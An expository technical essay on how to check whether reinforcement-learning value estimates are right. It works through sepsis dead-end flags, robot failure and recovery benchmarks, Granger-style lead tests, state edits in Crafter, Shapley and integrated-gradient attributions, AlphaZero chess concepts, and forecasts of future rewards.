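*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead-end as a state from which death is unavoidable whatever the treatment. Its grid-world example shows why a value can change long before the outcome. Whatever an agent does after entering the dead-end region, at each step it moves one cell towards a "death gate" with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays put. With a reward of −1 for death and no discounting, the correct value drops to −1 when the agent enters the region and stays there. An agent five moves from the gate dies about seven steps later on average.

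The hospital data came from 19,611 patients with sepsis, recorded in four-hour steps, and the test set held 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Two networks were trained on the data. The death network receives −1 when a patient dies, so the negative of its correct value is the lowest achievable probability of death. The recovery network receives 1 when a patient recovers, so its correct value is the highest achievable probability of recovery. A red flag requires the median value across the 25 possible treatments to be below −0.25 on the death network and below 0.75 on the recovery network. A yellow flag uses looser limits of −0.15 and 0.85.

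| Hours before the record ends | Red flag, died | Red flag, survived | Yellow flag, died | Yellow flag, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 17.1% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

Red flags were rare among survivors, but they also missed most deaths. At the four-hour rates, red flags across the whole test set would identify about 62 patients who died and 8 who survived, and miss 220 deaths. Each false alarm rate covers a single time step, but patients are assessed at many. If each four-hour step independently carried a 0.2% risk of a false red flag, 3.5% of survivors would get at least one in 72 hours. Real flags cluster in the same patients, so the true share is probably lower. Fatemi and colleagues chose the limits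 from histograms of test patients' values, so both error rates may be higher in new patients.

The limits are also far from the value of −1 that defines a dead-end. A red flag means an estimated risk of death of at least 25%, which is high but doesn't prove that death was unavoidable. The record can also end when doctors withdrew life support, rather than at the time of death.

Fatemi and colleagues also aligned patients' records at the time of each patient's first flag, using 77 patients who survived and 74 who died. On average, the values began to fall four to eight hours (one or two time steps) before the flag. Clinical measures changed direction at about the same time, and doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure increased sharply. But the flag is defined by the value, which partly accounts for the fall just before it. A sound analysis would align the records at an event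 recorded independently of the value estimates, such as the start of mechanical ventilation.

After the flag, the values improved slightly, which Fatemi and colleagues suggest may be a response to treatment. Noise could produce the same pattern. If a patient's true value stays at −0.10 and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.10 too high or too low, a yellow limit of −0.15 flags only the readings of −0.20. The next reading averages −0.10, so the patient seems to improve even though the true value hasn't changed. Noise does not as easily explain the later divergence, in which survivors' values kept improving and the other patients' values fell sharply.

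In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) replaced the average return with the average over the worst outcomes. They tested the method on 6,188 patients from a newer database, 836 of whom died. It gave warnings about ten hours earlier on average than the original method.

Part of that lead follows from arithmetic. If a patient's chance of death is p, the original death value is −p, while the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is −10p until it reaches −1 at a 10% risk. At a 5% risk, for example, the original value is −0.05 and the worst-tenth average is −0.5. The average therefore crosses any fixed limit at a lower risk, and so usually earlier, whether or not the critic has learned anything new. Flags also came earlier for survivors, by about as much as for patients who died.

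A fairer comparison varies the limits and plots the share of deaths flagged against the share of survivors flagged. The area under this curve, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.79 for the new method and 0.66 for the old one, so the warnings did improve. Most of the gain came from a penalty that lowers the values of treatments rare in the data. Adding this penalty to the old method, without the worst-outcome average, raised the area to 0.77.

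### Robots that slip and recover

Recent robotics studies compare value estimates over time with mistakes visible on video. Many of the models in these studies score progress towards a goal instead of the expected return of a stated policy, so a drop in the score means that the robot has lost progress, not necessarily that it will fail.

*LaST0.5* (2026) uses displayed examples to support its description of sudden drops in value as an accurate early warning of failure. In these examples, the value drops as the robot departs from the correct target, so the drop may precede the final failure but not the mistake itself. *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (2026) displays a success and a failure for each of ten tasks, and in the failures the score falls or stays low after a wrong action. *PF-RL* (2026) presents traces that flatten or fall when a grasp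 fails or an object slips, then rise once the robot recovers. A score that only counted elapsed time would keep rising, so these traces are at least evidence that the score depends on more than elapsed time.

Other studies measure the timing over many episodes. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains a value model on episodes in which the robot retries after a mistake. It measures how often the value drops near an annotated mistake, and whether the value is higher before the mistake and after the correction than in between. The new model did much better than the alternatives on these local tests. It was only competitive on a global score, the correlation between value and time order in successful episodes, but an estimate that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect score on that measure.

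*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 35 tasks with 2,792 test episodes. Annotators marked where each failure began and ended and when the result of a recovery attempt became visible. Some robots correct the error, some try and fail, and others carry on without trying, so the benchmark can distinguish a model that recognises recovery from one that only recognises corrective movements. Models that scored well on forward progress often responded poorly when the task went backwards, and some values rose when the video ran in reverse. Even good models had trouble recognising successful recoveries.

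These tests show whether the value estimate responds to a mistake at the right time, but we need a different comparison to show that it moves *before* the mistake.

### Testing for a lead

In a hypothetical example, a robot carries glasses to a sink while a sensor records its grip force. The event is a drop, defined as the force falling below 2 newtons while the robot holds a glass in the air. Before looking at any trace, researchers should fix this definition, what counts as a fall in value (say, residuals that sum to less than −0.1 over five steps), and how far ahead of a drop a warning counts (here, five steps).

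They then align the episodes with a drop so that the drop happens at step 0 in each, and average the traces. The value might start to fall at step −4 and the grip force at step −2, a lead of two steps. The spread across episodes matters because a few episodes where the value falls very early can make the average start falling sooner than it does in most episodes.

Aligned episodes contain no false alarms because every one ends in a drop. The researchers therefore need windows without a drop, matched for task, stage and similar grip force. Without matching, the value may seem to give a warning when it only reflects what the sensor already measured. The table gives results for two invented critics over the same 1,000 windows.

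| Recent grip force | Value fell | Windows | Drops that followed, critic A | Drops that followed, critic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Yes | 80 | 4 (5%) | 20 (25%) |
| Steady | No | 720 | 36 (5%) | 20 (3%) |
| Weakening | Yes | 160 | 64 (40%) | 72 (45%) |
| Weakening | No | 40 | 16 (40%) | 8 (20%) |

Once the grip force is known, critic A's value adds nothing to predictions of whether the object will be dropped. The risk is 5% when the grip is steady and 40% when it is weakening, whether or not the value fell. Without the grip force, the value is informative: drops followed 28% of the windows in which it fell and 7% of the others. Critic B's value improves predictions even when the grip force is known. It helps most when the grip is steady, where the risk is 25% if the value fell and 3% if it did not.

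A regression can use the sizes of the changes instead of yes-or-no categories. With x for the grip force, Δx for its change over one step and δ for the TD residual, a version with two past steps is

Δxₜ₊₁ = a + b₁Δxₜ + b₂Δxₜ₋₁ + c₁δₜ + c₂δₜ₋₁ + error.

Here δₜ is the latest residual known at time t. The researchers fit the equation with and without the c terms and compare the prediction errors on episodes not used for fitting. If the c terms reduce the error, past residuals help predict the next change in grip force, beyond what its own past predicts. Economists call this a test of Granger causality, although it measures prediction and doesn't establish a cause. Neighbouring steps are similar, so the researchers should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole episodes.

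Reversing the regression tests the critic, since predictable residuals are evidence of error. If past grip readings predict the next residual, the critic's value estimates lagged behind information it already had.

The value is calculated from the critic's inputs, so even an exact value can't improve on the best forecast of grip force that uses all of them. Critic B passes the test because its inputs include more than the sensor's past readings, such as a camera image of a wet glass. How impressive a lead is therefore depends on which inputs the competing forecast uses. If the value predicts grip force better than the sensor's past readings alone, that shows it combines useful signals, but a simple forecaster with the same camera might do better still.

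### What can produce a false lead

In both sepsis cohorts, the critic takes SOFA and the vital signs as inputs, so some agreement between them and the value is unavoidable. Nanayakkara and colleagues, for example, show a survivor's value falling about 25 hours after admission, just as SOFA rises and blood pressure measures fall. Their SOFA scores also summarise 24 hours of data, so a score may still reflect an old bad reading after the patient has begun to improve. A value that uses current blood pressure can then seem to predict the recovery.

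Both series can depend on the time left in an episode. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), a study of robot policies, sets its target in successful episodes to 0.99 raised to the number of steps left. Over 150 steps, this target rises from 0.22 to 1 whatever happens in the scene. It will correlate with anything else that grows towards the end, such as the number of objects put away, so the study records elapsed progress and time to go as baselines. Time remaining is also an input in hockey, so a test should compare moments with the same time on the clock.

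Treatment creates a further problem, because doctors respond to the same signs as the critic. In Fatemi and colleagues' work, the network that summarises the patient's state takes the last treatment as an input. If a doctor notices something missing from the record and raises the dose, the value can fall because of that decision. The fall would then come before the vital signs deteriorate but after the doctor became concerned. Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm, if the doctor acts on the same signs and the patient recovers. Matching on recent treatment as well as vital signs helps with the first problem, but we still can't tell what would have happened without treatment.

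Choosing examples by eye can make value estimates seem to move before the state does when the movement is only noise. If an estimate varies at random and falls noticeably in one window out of five, about four of every 20 failures will have a fall just before them, and any of those four would make a convincing figure.

### When a correct value should stay still

A trace can be correct even if it doesn't move before an event. If the robot's motor fails at random once in every thousand steps and gives no sign beforehand, the correct value always includes that risk and should fall only when the motor fails. An earlier fall would be either a coincidence or a sign that the failure was predictable.

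The value should also stay the same after events that don't affect the reward under the policy being evaluated. In Seaquest, the player can rescue divers for extra points and must surface to refill the submarine's oxygen. *Graying the black box* (2016) found that DQN's value estimates did not rise when a diver was available or on board, or when the submarine was close to refilling. The agent sometimes mistook divers for enemies and shot at them, and it scored about 5,000 points against about 100,000 for human experts. A diver on board is worth a great deal to a skilled player, but a flat value may be nearly correct for an agent that rarely turns divers into points. In that case, the fault lies in the policy.

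Opposite effects can cancel as well, for example when a shortcut doubles the reward but halves the chance of reaching it.

Before counting a flat trace as a failure, researchers should therefore check that the event was predictable from the critic's inputs and that it changed the return. For the robot, they could compare later returns in episodes with and without a drop, matched up to the moment before it. If a drop lowers the return by 0.5 on average and a quarter of the windows with a visible warning sign end in one, the correct value should fall by about 0.125 when the sign appears, minus any expected loss from drops that it already included. If the critic's estimate stays flat at that point, that is a failure, because the critic could have learned from its inputs that the sign lowers the expected return.

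## Editing the state to see what changes the value

In recorded episodes, many things change at once. A robot's grip may weaken just as its arm speeds up, and a value trace can't show which of the two the critic's estimate responded to. Anyone who controls the critic's input can separate them. They take a state s, change one element to make s′, leave everything else alone, and record

V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

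without any further training. The edit is the only difference between the inputs, so it must have caused any difference in the output. This shows what the estimate depends on. Finding out whether the estimate should have changed by that amount requires running the policy from both states.

### A value that falls as the agent succeeds

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited states in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and needs food, water and sleep to stay healthy. Each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, earns a reward of 1 the first time it happens in an episode. The player can have up to nine health points, and the reward is 0.1 for each point gained and −0.1 for each point lost. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, mining iron requires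 a stone pickaxe, and mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe.

The agent was trained with PPO, using a discount factor of 0.99 and a single random seed, and the network was studied after 10 billion steps. The agent sees only part of the map and has no memory. It collected a diamond in 35.0% of 10,000 test episodes, which had a median length of 632 steps.

In the plotted episode, the value estimate starts high, drops quickly as the agent collects achievements, and then stays near zero except for a brief rise around the time the agent collects a diamond. The estimate falls because each achievement is rewarded only once, not because the agent is in trouble. If an agent were certain to reach its last three achievements 10, 20 and 30 steps from now, the correct value would be 2.49 now, 1.74 after the first, 0.91 after the second and 0 after the third.

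An agent without memory has to infer from what it currently sees how much reward it has already collected. Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic used the inventory for this. When they took a state with an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn, the critic's value estimate generally fell.

They test such ideas on many states using what they call expected orderings. They make several versions of a state and use their knowledge of the game to rank them in advance. A state counts as a success only if the critic's outputs follow the ranking, with no ties. The success rate is the share of states that succeed.

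The inventory test used two observations from each episode, one from 20% of the way through and one from 80%, and swapped their inventories. The critic passed on an episode if it gave a lower value with the later inventory in both observations, which happened in 89.06% of episodes. A critic with random outputs would get both comparisons right 25% of the time if they were independent, or 50% if they were always both right or both wrong.

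The estimate clearly depends on the inventory, but the correct value of a swapped state is harder to determine. The swap gives an early player tools without changing the game's record of which achievements have already been rewarded. The player can still earn the reward for making each tool, and already has what it needs to mine a diamond, so the true return might rise while the estimate falls. But in training, a player with those tools had normally earned the rewards for making them, so a lower estimate is a reasonable forecast from what the agent can see.

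### Why the agent walked into lava

The agent ended the game by entering lava in 69.0% of the test episodes. The share was 78.0% in episodes with a diamond and 64.2% in the others. Lava ends the episode without any negative reward, whereas a player who starves from full health loses up to 0.9 in reward. Even losing health and fully recovering it slightly lowers the return, because the later gain is discounted more than the loss. For example, losing a health point and regaining it ten steps later changes the return by −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Ending the episode can therefore give the highest return when there is little left to gain.

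In 99.2% of cases, food, water or energy was at two or below just before the agent entered lava, and in 71.84% the value estimate was negative. The training rule is enough to explain this pattern, which Naderi and colleagues describe as depression causing suicide. If the estimate is −0.2 and the agent enters lava, the TD residual is 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2, so PPO makes that action more likely. Some of the deaths where the estimate wasn't negative may have been accidents.

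The negative estimates may be slightly wrong. If the agent is certain to enter lava on its next step, its return is 0. A negative value is correct only if the agent might instead do something that loses reward.

Naderi and colleagues then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, including in lava. With the same estimate of −0.2, entering lava now gives a residual of −1.8, so PPO makes it less likely. The second agent stopped killing itself in lava and did much better on the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant. Each version was trained only once, so part of the improvement could be luck. The second critic's estimates also include the expected penalty, so they are no longer forecasts of the original reward.

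### Tools, plants, water and food

The diamond test checks whether the critic's estimate reflects the rule that a diamond is useful only to a player with an iron pickaxe. It uses the state just before the first diamond in each episode, when the player is facing the diamond with the pickaxe in its inventory. Naderi and colleagues removed the pickaxe, replaced all visible diamonds with stone, or did both, and expected the original state to have the highest value of the four. They left out 21 states in which the player had the materials to make another pickaxe.

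The iron test works the same way with a stone pickaxe and leaves out 3,281 states for the same reason. The plant test replaces a ripe plant, which the player can eat, with an unripe one.

For water, they measured how much the estimate rises when water is in view:

Δ(h, r) = V̂(health h, water level r, water in view) − V̂(health h, water level r, no water in view)

They calculated Δ(health, water) for each combination of health (2 or 9) and internal water level (0 or 9), starting from states five steps before the agent drank. They expected Δ(2, 0), the effect for a weak and thirsty player, to be positive and the largest of the four. They repeated the test for food, using cows.

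| Test | Expected result | States | Success rate | Random outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory swap | Later inventory lower in both observations | 10,000 pairs | 89.06% | 25% to 50% |
| Diamond | Diamond with iron pickaxe highest of four | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron | Iron with stone pickaxe highest of four | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant | Ripe above unripe | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
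| Water | Δ(2, 0) positive and largest of four | 9,473 | 82.25% | just under 25% |
| Food | Δ(2, 0) positive and largest of four | 9,692 | 83.24% | just under 25% |

All the rates are far above those of random outputs. In the water test, the critic's estimates nearly always reflected thirst. For a weak player, water raised the estimate more at level 0 than at level 9 in 98.47% of states. The estimates reflected health less consistently. For a thirsty player, water raised the estimate more at health 2 than at health 9 in 85.63% of states. The food results show the same pattern.

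Naderi and colleagues also ran the tests on networks saved earlier in training. Success rates were erratic at first and rose once the agent began to collect the relevant achievement.

### What a high success rate leaves open

A critic can easily beat random outputs on the diamond test without learning that the player needs an iron pickaxe to mine the diamond. Suppose it adds 0.5 for a visible diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe. It passes every time, because the diamond raises its output by 0.5 whether or not the player has the pickaxe. A stricter test would compare the diamond's effect with and without the pickaxe. If a critic had learned the rule, the effect would be much smaller without the pickaxe. The water and food tests make this kind of comparison.

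In the diamond, iron and plant tests, the version that should get the higher value is also the only one the agent encountered. The other versions may combine things it rarely or never saw together, such as a player in front of a diamond without the pickaxe it needs. A critic that gave low values to anything unfamiliar would also pass these tests. The inventory swap avoids this problem because the edited version has to score higher in one comparison and lower in the other.

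The replacements also have side effects, which may account for part of the change in value. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, use the term "fat-hand" for an edit that unintentionally changes other relevant things. Replacing a diamond with stone removes the diamond but adds a block that a player with a pickaxe can mine, as Naderi and colleagues acknowledge. Replacing water with grass removes something to drink but opens a path.

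The experimenters' rankings can also be wrong, so a failed ordering doesn't show whether the critic or the ranking is at fault. By the reasoning of the diamond test, stone should be most valuable to a player with a wood pickaxe. Yet the critic typically gives stone a lower value with a wood pickaxe than without one. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the effect of the inventory and list it as a limitation of their method for common resources. But the critic may well be right, because a player with a wood pickaxe has usually already collected the reward for making it, and stone is easy to find anyway.

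All these results come from one trained network. The confidence intervals, which are within about one percentage point of each rate, account for the choice of episodes but not for variation between training runs with different seeds.

### Playing out the edited states

Naderi and colleagues didn't compare the critic's values for their edited states with the returns from playing those states out. Loading each version into the game and playing it out would show whether the expected ranking is right for this policy, and whether the critic's failures are real errors.

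The size of the changes also needs testing. A ripe plant raised the estimate by an average of 0.652 compared with an unripe one. If the agent eats the ripe plant at once for a reward of 1 and would never eat the unripe one, the correct difference is about 1, ignoring other rewards. If it were instead certain to eat the unripe plant 105 steps later, the correct difference would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵ = 0.65. The critic's figure could be accurate or much too small, and we can't determine which from the success rate of 99.31%.

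Large differences would take few runs to check. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, five runs of each version are enough to detect a difference of 0.65 at two standard errors, while detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 200 of each. For the inventory swap, the researchers would first have to decide whether to change the game's record of achievements along with the inventory, because the true return depends on that record.

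Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player scores by moving along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. They tested an agent based on DQN in a version of the game they had built so that they could move the player, remove or shift enemies, and add or fill in line segments. The agent's value estimates had small errors, roughly centred on zero, when the game began from its normal start, but they were consistently too high when it began from an edited one.

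In one example, filling in one segment cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten. After edits like this, the agent mostly stood still, and its game often ended before it had crossed any segments. An expert would probably have ranked the edited start only slightly below the normal one, since it leaves a little less to do. Agents that trained on starts with filled segments earned 77% of the usual reward, so these starts aren't especially hard. But the value estimate is meant to describe the original agent's policy, which failed there. A critic can therefore agree with an expert's ranking and still be badly wrong about that policy's return.

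### Dividing an estimate among features

Attribution methods start from a single estimate and divide it among the parts of the state. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the features of the state take the place of the players. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the prediction when i is revealed:

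φᵢ = E[v̂(C ∪ {i}) − v̂(C)]

C is the set of features revealed before i. v̂(C) is the average estimate over the states the policy visits in which those features have the same values as in this state. The Shapley values add up to the estimate for this state minus the average estimate over all visited states.

In one example, a car follows road signs. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10, so the value is 8 at the first sign and 9 at the second, with an average of 8.5. At the first sign, knowing either the direction or the distance lowers the prediction from 8.5 to 8. The two features split this drop of 0.5 equally, so each gets −0.25.

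Beechey and colleagues distinguish this from explaining an outcome, which means measuring how the return itself would change if the agent had to act without knowing a feature in that state. At the first sign, both features get 0 because a left turn leads to the destination by an equally long route. At the second sign, a wrong turn ends the trip with a return of −1. An agent that had to guess there would average 4 instead of 9, and this loss of 5 is split equally between the two features, so each gets 2.5.

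A feature can be vital to the agent's success but contribute nothing to the value estimate. In noughts and crosses, two optimal players always draw, so the value is 0 in every position they reach. When the method explains this prediction, it gives all nine squares 0 credit. When it explains the outcome, the opponent's two marks in a row get the most credit, because a player who couldn't see them might fail to block.

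A Shapley value can also be nonzero for a feature the critic ignores. A critic that used only the sign's direction would give the same −0.25 for distance, because direction and distance always go together on this route. Changing "10 miles" to "2 miles" on the first sign wouldn't change this critic's output, which would show that it ignores distance. But a sign pointing right with 2 miles on it never appears on the route. Beechey and colleagues average over visited states to avoid such inputs, arguing that a response to an undefined state has no clear interpretation. They also warn that their attributions don't reveal causes.

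Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, because each extra feature doubles the number of sets to consider. The researchers' Minesweeper example has a grid of only 16 squares, but that gives 65,536 sets for each state, close to the limit of what they consider feasible.

### Good news and bad news in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used integrated gradients, a method that needs less computation, on an agent trained with PPO to play CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the value is the chance of finishing the level, discounted by 0.999 per step. Integrated gradients scales the activations of a hidden layer from zero to their actual levels and adds up each one's effect on the value along the way. The paper calls positive contributions "good news" for the player and negative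 ones "bad news".

This helped explain sudden errors in the value. In one frame the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the network's coin detector. In another it fell from 94% to 85% because the player, crouching in gray-blue, looked like a buzzsaw. Both errors lasted a single step.

Hilton and colleagues checked whether they had identified the features correctly by changing the network's weights to block the signal for buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent raised the figure to 32.20%, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. These tests show that the feature matters for the agent's behaviour, but not whether its effect on the value estimate is the right size.

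The sign of an attribution can also mislead. In one frame, a buzzsaw detector made both positive and negative contributions at neighbouring positions. Hilton and colleagues suspect this is because some things nearly always appear together. If the end of a level should raise the value by 2 percentage points, and a coin and a long wall always appear there, the network can get the same estimate by adding 1 point for each or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall. Removing only the wall would show which of these the network had learned, but neither would give wrong estimates on the levels it trained on.

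Edits can also test explanations based on such pictures. Atrey and colleagues examined the popular claim that agents playing the Atari game Breakout learn to aim the ball at gaps in the wall of bricks. Heat maps of what influenced the network highlighted a gap, but when the researchers moved or mirrored the bricks, the highlighting didn't follow the gap. They also found 46 claims about agents that rested on such heat maps, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

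### Chess concepts in AlphaZero's value

When clean edits aren't possible, researchers can use regression to describe how the value varies across many states. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its value estimate is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They fitted the formula

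v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

to 100,000 positions at many stages of training. Each c is a chess concept, such as the difference in the number of knights, and the function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. It also makes the same advantage count for less in a position that is already winning. With an invented weight of 0.2 per pawn, an extra pawn raises the value from 0 to 0.20 in a level position, but only from 0.76 to 0.83 for a player who is already five pawns up.

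When the regression used only piece counts, its weights approached the values chess players usually give the pieces after about 128,000 training steps. The researchers then used broader scores from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Material, roughly the worth of each side's pieces, began to predict the value at around 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games between versions of the program from different stages of training. He judged that the program improved mainly in handling material between 16,000 and 32,000 steps, and in king safety between 32,000 and 64,000, which fits the regression well.

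The weights still don't show how the value would change if one concept changed and the others didn't. A player who is a knight ahead often has more mobility and more threats too, so the weight for knights can include some of the effect of those other advantages. McGrath and colleagues describe their evidence about concepts as correlational and explain why editing a position is difficult. For example, if a queen is pinned, meaning moving it would expose its king to check, an edit that makes the queen safe from capture puts the king in check and changes many other concepts. Changing the network's internal activations would leave the position intact, but it could make them so different from those in normal play that the network's output would no longer make sense.

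## Forecasting future rewards and states alongside the value

Editing a state shows what a value estimate depends on, but not which future rewards the estimate adds up. The risky action's 1.8 could come from an even chance of 4 or from a certain 2, and it isn't always possible to tell which from a trained agent's values alone. Some researchers therefore also train explicit forecasts, for example of the states an agent will visit, the reward it will receive at each step, or its future sensor readings. They can check these forecasts against what happens next, but even an accurate forecast may have nothing to do with how the agent arrives at its value.

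### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues keep a table of belief maps beside the Q-table. The map for a state and action, H(s, a), holds the expected number of future visits to every state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Under best play in the two-state example, the map for the risky action has a 1 for that action itself and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the best action at B. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the Q-value, 1 × 0 + 0.45 × 4 = 1.8. An action certain to lead to a third state, C, where the best action has a reward of 2, would also have a Q-value of 1.8, but its map would differ because it would have an entry of 0.9 for the best action at C.

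Whenever Q-learning updates its estimate for a state and action, the map changes too:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros elsewhere, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value at the next state. Q-learning uses the same learning rate η, recorded step and a*. The only change is that the map counts a visit where Q-learning counts a reward.

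The proof that the map always matches the Q-values is by induction. Let R be the table of rewards, and let H·R mean multiplying each entry of a map by its reward and adding up. Suppose that H·R = Q for every state and action before an update. Afterwards, the updated map gives

(1 − η)H(s, a)·R + η[1(s, a)·R + γH(s′, a*)·R] = (1 − η)Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a*)],

which is exactly the new Q-value. An update therefore can't break the match. If both tables start at zero, they match at the start, and so they match after every update. The proof assumes that each state-action pair has a fixed reward. In blackjack the reward for sticking depends on the dealer's cards, so Yau and colleagues added four end states, such as "hit and bust", to meet this condition.

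The match holds even while the Q-values are wrong, because the map reflects what the agent has learned so far, including its errors. Suppose η = 0.5 and the agent first takes the best action at B, then later reaches B by the risky action. Q(B, best) becomes 2 and Q(A, risky) becomes 0.9, half its correct value. The map for the risky action now has 0.225 for the best action at B, and 0.225 × 4 is also 0.9.

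If the Q-values started at 5 and the map at zero, the first update at B would give a Q-value of 4.5, but the map would account for only 2 of it. Each further visit would halve the gap. Yau and colleagues note that a map that starts with random values still converges to the true visit counts, but until then it may not explain the Q-values.

Deep networks start with random weights, so the first step of the induction fails. The later steps fail too, because the map and the Q-values come from separate networks. In cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the value network has 4 inputs and the map network has 162. A training step on one has no exact counterpart in the other, so even networks that matched at the start would stop matching as they trained.

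Researchers can still multiply a network's map by the rewards and compare the result with its Q-value. For tables in cartpole, the two agreed except for rounding errors. But this is a weak test of a network, because any entry with a reward of zero drops out of the sum. In blackjack, going bust and losing to the dealer give the same reward, so a map could predict one in place of the other and still give the right Q-value.

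The undertrained blackjack agent described earlier shows what the map adds to simulation. In the plotted state, the player has 7 and the dealer shows 5. One card can't take a total of 7 past 21, so any bust must come from a later draw. A small set of past games can distort this forecast. Suppose the set contains ten draws made at a total of 14, and seven of those draws went bust. The true chance of going bust is 6 in 13, or 46%. The Q-value and the map would both learn from a bust rate of about 70%, while simulations of the real game would show 46%.

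An agent's forecast can differ from simulation even when the agent hasn't learned anything false. In cartpole, rerunning the simulation from the same start gives the same path every time, but the agent's forecast map spreads over many states. Yau and colleagues attribute this to the agent's coarse view of the state, which puts many different starting positions into the same bin.

Belief maps can also show how two actions differ. In a game where a taxi fetches and delivers a passenger, subtracting one action's map from another's revealed two equally good routes. The method is hard to scale up, though. The taxi game has 500 states and six actions, so its Q-table has 3,000 entries. A full belief map has 3,000 entries for each of those, or nine million in total.

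### One forecast for each future step

Forecasting rewards takes far less space than forecasting states. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) replace the single Q-value with a list. For each action, the network outputs the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps, plus the expected total discounted reward after that. The list sums to the Q-value.

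In the two-state example, the safe action pays 1 at the first step. The risky action pays nothing at the first step and 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average at the second, so

Q(A, risky) = 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

The two lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1.8). Unlike the Q-values, they show when the agent expects the reward. But a certain reward of 2 at the second step would also give (0, 1.8), so this method can't distinguish the two cases, although a belief map can.

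The training targets shift the list by one place, because a reward that is three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move. The target for the first output is the reward that has just arrived. The target for each later output is γ times the output one place earlier at the next state, for the action with the highest total there. If the risky action leads to B, where the list is (4, 0), the target is (0, 3.6). If the episode ends instead, the target is (0, 0), and the average of the two targets is (0, 1.8). Each forecast depends only on forecasts over shorter horizons, except the last output, whose target also includes its own estimate at the next state.

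Towers and colleagues found that training only on the total of the predicted future rewards didn't produce the right list of individual rewards. This makes sense, since different lists can have the same total, such as (1.8, 0) and (0, 1.8).

They retrained existing DQN agents on three Atari games and used a 40-step horizon for their examples. In one frame of *Space Invaders*, the forecast had sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead and spread later rewards over several steps. In *Seaquest*, the forecast peaked earlier if the agent fired at once than if it waited. The two forecasts then converged, evidently because the agent expected to fire soon anyway.

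The evidence that the forecasts are accurate is indirect. With a horizon of 25 steps and one training run per game, the retrained agents scored 399 in *Breakout* (versus 387 for the original agent), 1,444 in *Space Invaders* (versus 1,324) and 2,756 in *Ms. Pacman* (versus 2,433). The new Q-values were also close to the original ones. Neither result tests whether rewards arrive at the forecast steps, since errors at different steps can cancel in the total. A direct test would be to play the game many times from one frame and count how often a reward arrives six steps later.

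Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, did compare forecasts for single steps with the truth. Their method takes a finished policy and trains forecasters for it afterwards. It learns the value over one step, over two steps and so on, with the target

r + γQₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

for the value over k steps, where a′ is the action that the policy picks next. Subtracting neighbouring values then isolates each step. The risky action is worth 0 over one step and 1.8 over two, so the expected reward at the second step is (1.8 − 0)/0.9 = 2. Because the targets need only one recorded step at a time, the method can also learn from data in which the agent tried actions that the policy wouldn't pick.

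If the forecaster predicts events instead of rewards, each forecast is a probability. For the risky action, it would predict a 50% chance of collecting 4 at the second step, which does distinguish that action from one with a guaranteed reward of 2.

The test was a taxi game with limited fuel and a 10% chance that traffic blocks any move. With 10 units of fuel, the forecasts showed the taxi collecting its passenger after four or five steps. With 9 units, they showed it refuelling first. Ruggeri and colleagues calculated the exact probabilities from the rules of the game and compared them with the forecasts over 30 steps, in states from 10,000 episodes. The table shows typical errors in percentage points, calculated as the square roots of their mean squared errors.

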